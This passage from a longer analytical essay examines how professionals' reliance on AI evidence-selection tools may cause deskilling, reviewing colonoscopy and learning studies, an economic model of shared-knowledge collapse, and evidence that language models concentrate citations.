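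For teachers and social workers, a, c and f are mostly unknown. The medical experiments had an agreed correct answer for each case, but nobody can say for certain which parenting programme would have been best for a particular mother, even afterwards. A social worker can still reject a programme for a definite reason, such as every trial having excluded parents with depression. Without such a reason, the social worker has little basis for overriding the system. The social worker also has much less basis for deferring to it than a doctor has, because Raz's argument for deference depends on a track record, which the system may not have in social work.

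## How practitioners lose skills or never acquire them

A practitioner who no longer reads trials or rulings will probably correct fewer of a selection system's errors. In the earlier example, the practitioner raised accuracy from 90% to 91.4% by correcting half of the system's errors. If lack of practice cuts that share to 30%, accuracy drops to 89.4%, and the practitioner would do better to follow the system every time.

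### Which skills the system takes over

Using evidence takes the four skills that Guyatt and colleagues listed, plus the ability to notice when the chosen action has failed. A system that selects evidence replaces only some of this work.

| Skill | What the system does | What the practitioner still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Sometimes rewords it | Decide what to ask, such as whether to ask only about drugs |
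| Searching | Nearly all of it | Look elsewhere for what the system missed |
| Appraisal | Picks and summarises the studies | Open them and look for flaws |
| Applying the result | Drafts advice for the case as described | Add missing details and judge whether the advice fits |
| Noticing failure | Usually nothing | All of it |

Practitioners get the least practice at searching, because the system does it every time. They can still appraise the evidence, but they no longer have to, because the summary already gives an answer.

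Doctors need to know what to expect from a treatment to notice that it is failing. Relying on a machine to select the evidence can therefore weaken this skill, even though the doctor still does the follow-up. A doctor who has read only that a blood pressure drug is "recommended" has less idea when to start worrying than one who has read the trials and knows roughly how far the pressure should fall and by when.

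### Four kinds of loss

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. For example, a lawyer who used to trace rulings through later cases may no longer be able to do it well after years of asking a machine. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill at all, as when a trainee never learns to trace rulings because the machine always does it. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) adds "mis-skilling", in which a learner picks up a flawed skill that looks like real learning. For instance, chatbots tend to find large trials and miss small ones, so a trainee who learns from them might conclude that nobody has studied a treatment in frail patients when small trials have.

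Never-skilling may be the most pressing concern in medicine, because the heaviest users of OpenEvidence graduated within the last ten years. Tsim and colleagues cite a survey in which 85.5% of medical trainees used AI tools for clinical decisions, writing or research, and 97.1% had received no formal teaching about AI.

The evidence for mis-skilling is thinner. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw none, and their confidence stopped tracking their accuracy. This shows that a machine's errors can affect a decision. To show that students learn the errors, researchers would have to retest the students later without the AI.

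A profession can also lose skill because the cases stop coming, even if no individual forgets anything. British laboratories used to screen cervical samples mainly by microscope. They now test for human papillomavirus first and examine cells mainly when they find the virus. In a review of deskilling, Heudel, Crochet and Filori report that the change cut microscope work by 80% to 85%, and that the number of laboratories fell from 45 to eight. The cause was a better test, not AI, but far fewer places can now train people to read the slides. Similarly, if a law firm stopped asking its trainees for research memos, the partners would still know how to write them but no trainees would be learning.

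### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

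*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

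Before the doctors began using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI's markings and paid less attention without them. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the image when a detection system was on.

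This was a before-and-after comparison, although Heudel and colleagues call it a randomised trial. Other things also changed. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that heavier workloads could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits.

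Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. It is also unclear whether the later patients who had an examination without AI were chosen at random.

Two of the study's results suggest that the patients or the working conditions had changed. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. Randomised trials of such systems show a gain of about eight points, so the rate with AI should have been well above the old one if nothing else had changed. The difference could be chance, and the doctors may have become less careful even with the AI on, but fewer adenomas among the later patients would explain why detection fell both with and without AI.

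The decline was also very uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though this difference between the groups could easily be chance. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matter most for cancer, hardly changed.

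The study is a good reason to investigate deskilling but weak evidence that it has happened. If AI did cause the fall, a change in practitioners' attention seems more likely than a loss of ability, because the fall appeared so quickly.

### Two studies that found no lasting loss

A Japanese hospital installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*) followed the doctors from 2021 to 2023 and compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the hospital installed the AI kept improving, even in the rooms without it. Doctors with lower initial rates showed no significant change in those rooms.

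*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the results reassuring but notes that they come from a single centre and that the team included developers of the AI system. Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve through experience alone. The AI could have slowed their learning, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in the same journal, suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Doctors in the Japanese study found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it, and also more of the larger adenomas. Such distraction would be a serious fault in the tool, but it concerns how doctors perform while using AI, not whether they lose skills. The patients may also have differed, since an invasive cancer is usually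 harder to overlook than a small adenoma.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compares the same doctors before, during and after a period with AI. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies beforehand, and six had done more. The researchers measured how often each group found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

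| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After adjustment for changes in the patients, their rate afterwards showed no clear difference from the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34), although the unadjusted rate was higher. The experienced doctors did not gain from the AI, and their rate showed no clear fall afterwards (0.93, 0.76 to 1.12). The data do not rule out a modest loss in either group, especially as three of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations each in the last phase.

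The Norwegian and Polish results can both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. Doctors who usually have help may look less carefully without having lost the skill. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline in finding them.

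### Experiments on learning and persistence

Experiments on learners give stronger evidence of harm because researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used a particular library, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. All had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

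Anthropic reports that in Shen and Tamkin's study there, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper also reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing queries. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and probably learned how to fix them by having to do it alone.

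Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. Twelve of them had it write or repair most of their code, and these groups averaged below 40%. Another twelve asked about concepts or asked for explanations, and averaged 65% or more. The four who kept asking the AI to find and fix their errors scored lowest, at 24%, and were the slowest. Two people let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with.

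Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that people develop an ability by attempting, failing and revising, so when a tool does these things for learners, they don't develop the ability, even if the result looks expert. This explanation fits the programmers' quiz results, but it is probably too strong as a general rule, since beginners also learn a lot from well-explained examples.

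Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people also give up sooner after using AI. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomised experiments, two with fractions and one with reading questions. One group had an AI assistant based on GPT-5 beside the problems that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three final problems alone. People could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

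| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment is not reliable. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could meet this requirement by asking for the answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. The second experiment tested people before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank to six points. The difference in skipping in that experiment could have been due to chance, although it was statistically significant in the reading experiment.

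Liu and colleagues suggest that once people have seen a machine finish a task in seconds, doing it alone feels slower and harder. This could affect practitioners too, since reading a trial report takes far longer than reading a summary. But the participants had no client and nothing at stake, and the researchers tested them minutes after taking the AI away. A doctor worried about a bleeding patient has more reason to persist. The experiments can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows over years of use.

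### Does this apply to evidence appraisal?

None of these studies tested whether people can judge a piece of research. Colonoscopy requires spotting a small growth in a moving image, and the experiments tested programming, fractions and reading. The nearest equivalent is finding errors in code, because it also involves working out why something that looks right is wrong. The programmers with AI fell furthest behind on this skill, but one hour with a code library is weak evidence about the effects of years of medical practice.

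Direct evidence on deskilling is scarce even within medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested skill after exposure to AI, the Polish study. The review therefore contains no measurement of evidence appraisal before and after AI use.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that records of use show what people do with AI but not what they could do without it. For example, the 271 million questions that clinicians put to OpenEvidence don't show how well those clinicians would manage without it. Fan proposes linking such records, with users' consent, to separate tests of ability, and randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback. To test appraisal skills, researchers could ask trainees to judge unfamiliar trial reports with planted flaws, at the start and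 again after a year. If trainees who got hints improved more than those who got finished answers, the design of the tool would be at fault rather than AI as such.

Doctors may also have less skill to lose than the word "deskilling" implies, because many relied on other people's summaries long before chatbots and never became expert at appraisal. The larger risk for these doctors is that they stop reading general summaries and working out whether each one applies to their patient.

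### When it is safe to let a skill go

Professions regularly abandon skills, often to their clients' benefit. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the term "skill reallocation" in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study. When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can focus on something else. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps may inspect the hidden folds of the bowel more thoroughly. On this view, worse performance without AI is not in itself a reason to use AI less, provided hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when it is unavailable or wrong.

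Calculators are an encouraging precedent. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But they also note that AI might differ, because a language model can compose the whole answer, while a calculator leaves the student to decide what to calculate.

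A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the tool being available. Let g be the rise in a doctor's detection rate when AI is on, and l the fall when it is off, both measured from the rate before AI arrived. If AI is on in a share p of examinations, patients gain overall when

pg > (1 − p)l, or p > l/(g + l).

Suppose the whole Polish fall of 6.0 points was real. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. On these figures, patients gain if AI is on more than 43% of the time. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors in such trials had already become worse at working without AI, which would exaggerate its benefit. If those doctors had lost the full 6.0 points, AI would raise detection only 2.1 points above the old rate, and it would have to be on more than 74% of the time for patients to gain. In both cases, patients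 gain if the hospital never switches AI off.

The size of the gain is uncertain. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports an American study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals, in which detection rose with AI at every level of skill. But the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing. The trials also tested AI largely with doctors who had learned to find adenomas without it, and the gain may be smaller for a generation that never did.

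A doctor with a system that selects evidence on their phone can use it nearly all the time, so it matters little if they perform worse without it. The danger is that the system gives a wrong answer while working normally and the doctor no longer has the skill to notice.

Margondai and colleagues summarise 2014 research in which cockpit automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to letters about their own study, cite other research in which manual flying suffered too. Judging whether a machine's answer is wrong is more like diagnosing a failure than handling the controls, so the 2014 findings offer little reassurance even if manual skills do last.

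Practitioners can safely give up a skill if the tool that replaces it is available whenever they would need the skill, and if people without the skill can still tell when the tool has failed. No other skill they need should depend on the one they give up. Someone must also keep the skill for cases the tool can't handle, and be near enough to help in time.

Keyhole surgery shows how hard it is to keep a skill for cases where the usual method fails. Surgeons now remove most gallbladders through a few small cuts, and younger surgeons have done few open operations. When bleeding or scar tissue hides the view, the surgeon can usually see that there is a problem and switch to open surgery. The remaining open operations are mostly the difficult ones, so surgeons with little practice in open surgery must use it on the hardest cases. Letting the skill lapse is reasonable in a hospital with an experienced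 colleague nearby, but much less so in a remote one.

Most doctors could probably do without the skill of writing database queries, because medical librarians still have it and a doctor who suspects a poor search can ask for another. Appraisal is much harder to do without. An answer that rests on the wrong trials looks just like a good one, and doctors need to understand a trial to apply its results or notice when they don't hold in practice. The most useful part of appraisal is being able to find out whom a trial included, what it compared and what it measured, and not every doctor needs to check the statistics as well. The equivalent for lawyers is reading the ruling itself, which is also the only way to learn whether its facts resemble the client's.

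### Practising without AI

The most common proposal for preserving skill is regular work with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for routine work or simulation, and Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in another letter on the Polish study, recommend it for trainees. Neither letter cites a trial showing that it works.

The Polish study casts doubt on this remedy. Doctors still worked without AI in 47% of the examinations studied after it arrived, and detection fell in those unaided examinations. If AI caused the fall, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Deliberate practice with feedback might be more effective than merely working without AI, but researchers would need to test that.

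Switching the AI off can also harm patients. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in 39.5% of examinations with AI and 31.9% before it, so about eight patients in every 100 might have a polyp missed when these doctors practise without AI. Evidence appraisal is safer to practise, because a doctor can do it on a case that is already closed. Once a week, the doctor could take an AI answer they acted on, read its two most important trials without looking at the summary, and then compare their conclusions with it. This would take perhaps half an hour.

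People told to work without AI may use it anyway. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about 35% and 25% of those given this instruction did. A hospital that wants unaided practice will probably have to set aside time for it and supervise it.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Practitioners who commit to an answer before seeing the machine's answer keep practising how to frame a question and apply evidence to a case. The effect on immediate decisions is mixed, since people who have made up their minds may resist good advice. It is unknown whether the habit preserves skill over months, and none of the experiments above tested this.

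Studies of learners provide some indirect support. In the improved fractions experiment, people who said they had used the AI for hints later solved 76% of the problems alone, compared with 65% for those who had mostly asked for answers. But people who ignored the AI solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group that never had it, so the more able or determined people probably chose to use it less. Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised study by Bastani and colleagues, in which practising mathematics with GPT-4 lowered high-school students' later results when they worked without it. A version designed as a tutor did less harm. The randomised study is better evidence because the students did not choose which version they used.

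The main drawback is time. Two extra minutes on each of 15 questions a day would add up to half an hour, which few busy doctors will accept. The time is easier to justify for trainees, because learning is part of their job. An experienced doctor could do it for a few questions a week, preferably those where an error would do the most harm.

### Testing unaided competence

Tests can reveal a loss of skill that practitioners would not notice themselves, though they do not restore the skill. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students, of whom 95% to 98% overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately.

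Results from ordinary work are usually too noisy to judge one person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in a single doctor, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations before the fall and 820 after it. The Polish doctors averaged 42 before and 34 after. The problem is worse for teachers and social workers, who see fewer comparable cases and often never learn what would have happened otherwise.

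A set exercise needs far fewer cases. A professional body could give practitioners ten short answers with their sources and plant a serious flaw in half of them, such as reliance on a trial that excluded patients like the one in the question, or on a ruling that a higher court has overturned. The share of flaws each person finds, and the share of sound answers they wrongly reject, would help show whether their overrides are likely to do more good than harm. However, someone has to write new exercises every year, and practitioners who know they are being tested will check more carefully than they do when busy at work.

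Tsim and colleagues describe a trainee doctor whose AI-written note was "flawless" but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. Supervisors can look for this problem by asking trainees why they chose a treatment and which fact about the patient would have changed their mind, which takes about two minutes.

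## How private reliance can erode a profession's shared knowledge

When a doctor works out why a normal dose made a patient bleed, that patient benefits, and other patients may too if the doctor publishes the case or tells colleagues. A doctor who gets the right dose from a selection system may treat the patient just as well, but learns less that is worth passing on. Relying on the system can therefore be sensible for every doctor even though the profession as a whole learns less.

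One professional's reliance on AI can erode the knowledge that the whole profession shares. Economists call such an effect on people who had no part in a decision an externality. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this one mathematically. In the model, more accurate AI improves decisions today but can make later ones worse, and under some conditions it destroys shared knowledge altogether.

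### Two kinds of knowledge

Practitioners in the model need general knowledge, which applies across their field, and case-specific knowledge. For the 78-year-old with the irregular heartbeat, general knowledge includes how much each blood thinner lowers the risk of stroke and raises the risk of bleeding. Case-specific knowledge includes the patient's failing kidneys and recent stomach bleed. Case-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, because a doctor who doesn't know how a drug leaves the body can't use the result of a kidney test.

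A practitioner who studies a case gains information about that case, a private signal, and also produces a small public signal that helps colleagues with other cases. Only the private signal rewards the effort, because one person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to make a difference to that person. AI advice replaces the private signal but adds nothing to the public one.

In medicine, the public signal might be a case report or a patient's enrolment in a trial. A doctor who has looked into a question and found it unsettled has a reason to suggest enrolling, but one who has read a confident answer may not realise that the question is open. Lawyers contribute by arguing new points that lead to new rulings. Peer discussion matters too, probably more so for teachers and social workers, who have few trials. Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet (2026), in *AI and the Future of Humanity's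 Knowledge*, point out that asking a person a question also passes on context that nobody asked for, and that this conversation doesn't happen when people ask a machine instead.

### How the model works

The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. An answer counts as right if it falls within one unit of the truth, and G(p) is the chance of a right answer at precision p. Each extra unit of precision raises that chance by less than the one before. Going from 1 to 2 raises it from 68% to 84%, but going from 4 to 5 raises it only from 95% to 97%.

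Let X be the precision of general knowledge now and X′ its precision in the next period. In slightly simplified notation,

1/X′ = 1/(X + λNe) + Σ².

Here e is each practitioner's effort, N is the number of practitioners who pool what they learn, and λ is how much a unit of effort adds to general knowledge. Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods, for instance through new drugs, diseases or laws. Effort raises the precision X and change lowers it, so X shrinks towards zero without effort.

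Effort e costs e^α/α, where α sets how steeply the cost rises. Practitioners stop where a little more effort would cost as much as it brings them:

Δ × G(X) × μ × g(s + μe + τ) = e^(α−1).

The right side is the marginal cost. On the left, Δ is the extra value of getting the case right when the general knowledge is also right, G(X) is the chance that the general knowledge is right, and μ is the precision that a unit of effort adds on the case. The brackets contain the total precision on the case, made up of what the practitioner starts with (s), what effort adds (μe) and what the AI adds (τ). The slope of G is g, the gain from a little more precision.

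Better AI raises τ. Since g falls as precision rises, effort yields less, so practitioners put in less. General knowledge then declines, which lowers G(X) and further reduces the reward for effort. The equation omits the benefit to colleagues because practitioners do not take it into account.

The table shows the long-run outcome for invented numbers (α = 2, Δ = μ = s = 1, λN = 100, Σ² = 0.25). A decision succeeds only if both kinds of knowledge are right.

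| Precision of AI advice (τ) | Effort compared with no AI | General knowledge right | Case right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 93% | 72% | 68% |
| 2.5 | 17% | 87% | 94% | 82% |
| 5 | 3% | 74% | 99% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40% | 99.9% | 40% |

Results are best when the AI's advice has a precision of about 2.5. Beyond that, advice on the case is already so good that further improvement adds little, while the loss of general knowledge does increasing harm. At a precision of 10, the profession does much worse than it did without AI. Yet it is reasonable for each practitioner to use the AI, because they do better with it than without it, given the general knowledge they inherited.

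Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare generally has a single peak like this, under a mild condition on how much practitioners know about a case beforehand. They don't estimate where the peak is for any real profession, so we can't tell from the model whether current tools are past it.

### When shared knowledge can collapse

In the example, general knowledge would recover if the AI disappeared. Whether it can get stuck at zero depends on whether α is above or below 1.25.

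Suppose general knowledge, X, is already very low and then falls to a tenth of that level. The effort needed to maintain it falls to a hundredth, because near zero the loss from change is proportional to X². The effort that practitioners choose is proportional to X^(1/(2(α − 1))). With α = 2, it falls only to about a third, which is more than enough, so knowledge grows back. With α = 1.2, it falls to 0.3%, which is too little, so knowledge keeps falling towards zero. The two exponents are equal at α = 1.25.

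Below 1.25, a profession has a tipping point. Effort sustains the profession's general knowledge if that knowledge starts above the tipping point. If it starts below, knowledge and effort decline together to zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and past a certain accuracy, both fall to zero regardless of how much knowledge the profession starts with.

An α of 1.25 means that a 1% cut in the reward for effort reduces effort by about 4%. This would be a strong response, but Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure it. They suggest that training requirements make effort less sensitive in medicine. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from their own institute, concludes that AI erodes shared knowledge in such professions without eliminating it. For doctors and lawyers, the gradual decline in the table is therefore a more realistic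 worry than collapse, though it can still be severe.

### Do practitioners learn only for the payoff?

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) give the fullest published critique in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. They call the sensitivity of effort the "unmeasured linchpin" of the model and argue that liability, licensing and reputation keep professionals learning even when a machine answers well. neosimbionte, in *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, adds curiosity, craft and competition. These motives are real, but they don't cover every skill. Long before AI offered an alternative, many of Guyatt and colleagues' trainees had no wish to become expert at appraisal.

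The model also treats everyone in a cohort as identical. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model omits senior experts whose main work is maintaining and passing on knowledge. Their effort doesn't depend on the reward that AI removes, so general knowledge would never fall to zero.

This objection is strong. If such experts in the example supply a tenth as much general knowledge as all practitioners did before AI, 84% of decisions succeed at an AI precision of 10, instead of 40%. A small, steady supply helps this much because the first units of general knowledge are the most valuable. Medicine already has people in this role, including trial researchers, Cochrane reviewers and guideline panels. But they retire, and their successors need somewhere to learn the skill.

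Another simplification is that the AI's advice on cases stays equally accurate while general knowledge decays. In reality, a selection system with no new studies to retrieve would give increasingly outdated answers, which would give practitioners a reason to work harder again. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) models a similar feedback, in which AI displaces human work at first, but the displacement partly reverses as data quality deteriorates. This feedback would help only if practitioners noticed the decline.

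The best evidence for the mechanism comes from programming. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study of Stack Overflow, a public forum where programmers answer each other's questions. Questions there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. Programmers clearly asked less in public, but they may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company documents. Programmers also don't need a licence, so the fall is weak evidence of how doctors or lawyers would respond.

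### When AI adds to general knowledge

The assumption that AI supplies no general knowledge fits selection systems poorly, because their main purpose is to find such knowledge. The model also assumes that practitioners already know everything their community knows, but doctors have never had time to read it all.

Acemoglu and colleagues test a version of their model in which better AI also improves pooling. General knowledge still vanishes as AI becomes very accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough to make up for the lost effort. In their example, pooling would have to be about 400 times as effective to keep general knowledge at its original level when AI precision is 10. Such a large increase is more plausible than it sounds because practitioners publish very little of what they learn from cases. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that AI could help clinicians turn difficult cases into publishable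 reports, producing more shared knowledge with less effort.

AI can also make discoveries. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, and there were more striking cases in 2026. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* describes one from October, when OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. The baseline assumption is now false as a claim about AI in general.

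The assumption that new knowledge depends on human work remains more reasonable for the professions than for mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish fields where a machine can check a result, such as formal proofs, from fields where checking is slow or costly. A computer can verify a proof quickly, but researchers have to follow 78-year-olds with failing kidneys for months to learn whether a blood thinner is safe for them. AI may suggest what to test and speed up the analysis, but someone still has to enrol the patients. Similarly, a new legal argument doesn't become law until a court accepts it.

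Adding AI discoveries to the model, like adding Robbins's experts, keeps general knowledge from falling to zero, though more accurate advice still lowers human effort. By the earlier arithmetic, discoveries worth a tenth of practitioners' former contribution would prevent most of the damage. How alarming the model is therefore depends heavily on the first assumption.

It also affects the choice of remedy. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator could raise long-run welfare by deliberately making AI advice less accurate. If general knowledge has fallen too low, the regulator would first withhold the advice entirely for a time. Kallel and El Louadi reply that no developer wants to degrade its own product. A doctor would also find it hard to justify worse advice to a patient. In the model, better pooling of knowledge always helps and harms nobody, but the AI accuracy that a profession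 can withstand rises only with the logarithm of its pooling capacity. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, also favours public institutions that check and share knowledge, because he thinks markets reward prediction and neglect validation and replication.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Reliance on one system also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose 1,000 practitioners answer questions alone and each get 10% wrong, with independent errors. About 100 will be wrong on any one question. Those who ask a colleague will usually hear a different answer and have a reason to look again.

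If all 1,000 professionals instead follow a system that errs on 5% of questions, the average number of wrong answers per question falls from 100 to 50. But they all get the same questions wrong, so asking a colleague no longer reveals the error.

If practitioners talk to each other, the less accurate group can end up making fewer mistakes. Suppose two independent practitioners compare answers and look up the correct one whenever they disagree. An error then remains only if both are wrong, which happens on 1% of questions. Two practitioners who follow the system and compare answers still get 5% wrong, though the independent pair does far more work.

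Practitioners were never fully independent, since they read the same textbooks and guidelines, and a bad guideline can mislead a whole profession too. Selection systems also vary their answers, so not everyone would get the same mistake. And a shared error is easier to correct once someone finds it, because the company that runs the system can fix it for all users at once. The amount of harm depends mainly on how long the error takes to find. That may be years if the harm is slow to appear and everyone follows the same recommendation, which leaves no other cases for comparison.

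Using several specialised systems might help. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed a summary back to them. In the model, replacing specialised local systems with a single global one makes people's long-run beliefs less accurate on at least one of the matters they are learning about. This theoretical result supports using separate tools only if they draw on different material, so two products that favour the same studies would offer little protection.

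### Do AI tools narrow the literature a field uses?

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested whether different models favour the same studies. They took 120 real papers on one machine-learning technique and gave eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic random sets of 30. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, shuffled the dates and left out the citation counts. Each model wrote short reviews and opinion pieces that could cite at most ten papers from a set.

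The twelve papers that a model cited most received 23% to 30% of its citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper appeared in about 30 sets. The models' citation choices were so similar that even the best mixture of models kept 55% of the excess concentration. A doctor who checks one chatbot's answer against another's may therefore get much the same selection of papers twice.

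Eight human experts did the same task for 53 of the sets, and their combined choices were spread about as evenly as random choices would be. But one expert did most of the work, so the result is weak evidence about experts in general. An even spread also isn't necessarily better, because the models may agree on papers that are more useful. Without the limit of ten citations, the models cited most of the papers in each set and showed no clear preference.

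Models also favour highly cited work. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that the typical paper cited by each of ten models had 359 to 1,132 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for the typical paper in the same fields. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology and had six models fill the gaps. The models chose older works than those originally cited, with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations.

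The replacement sentences were also less critical. The human authors disputed or contrasted the cited work in 19% of cases and the models in 11% to 17%. If this carries over to medicine, doctors will read less about trials that contradict the accepted view. But human selection is also narrow, because the human authors often cited people close to them professionally, while the models cited people more distant from those authors.

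Research may be narrowing too. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. The study covers all uses of AI in research, so literature searches may have little to do with the narrowing. Ryu's *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production* describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans that offers one possible explanation. In the model, scientists choose questions close to what AI can already handle because other people can then make more use of the answers.

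None of these studies measured what practitioners read. In the nearest medical evidence, Lotan and colleagues found that OpenEvidence's references were unevenly concentrated across journals, but this does not show whether doctors' reading has narrowed. A doctor who used to skim two journals may well see more studies through the tool, even if all doctors now see the same ones. OpenEvidence could find out from its records by measuring how many different studies its answers cite each month and what share of the references goes to the most cited few.

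## What a failed intervention shows

When a whole profession follows the same wrong recommendation, the first sign may be that patients do worse than they should. Suppose the 78-year-old with the irregular heartbeat takes the blood thinner the system recommended and has a stroke four months later. This is a failed intervention, meaning a recommended action that did not bring the expected result, whatever the cause. The stroke is some evidence against the recommendation, but patients on the best available treatment can also have strokes.

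### Five causes of failure

The stroke may be bad luck, since blood thinners prevent many strokes but not all. The trials behind the recommendation may have been wrong, for example because of a flawed design. The system may have left out trials that found no benefit. The trials may have been sound but included only patients with healthy kidneys. Or the patient may have skipped half the doses.

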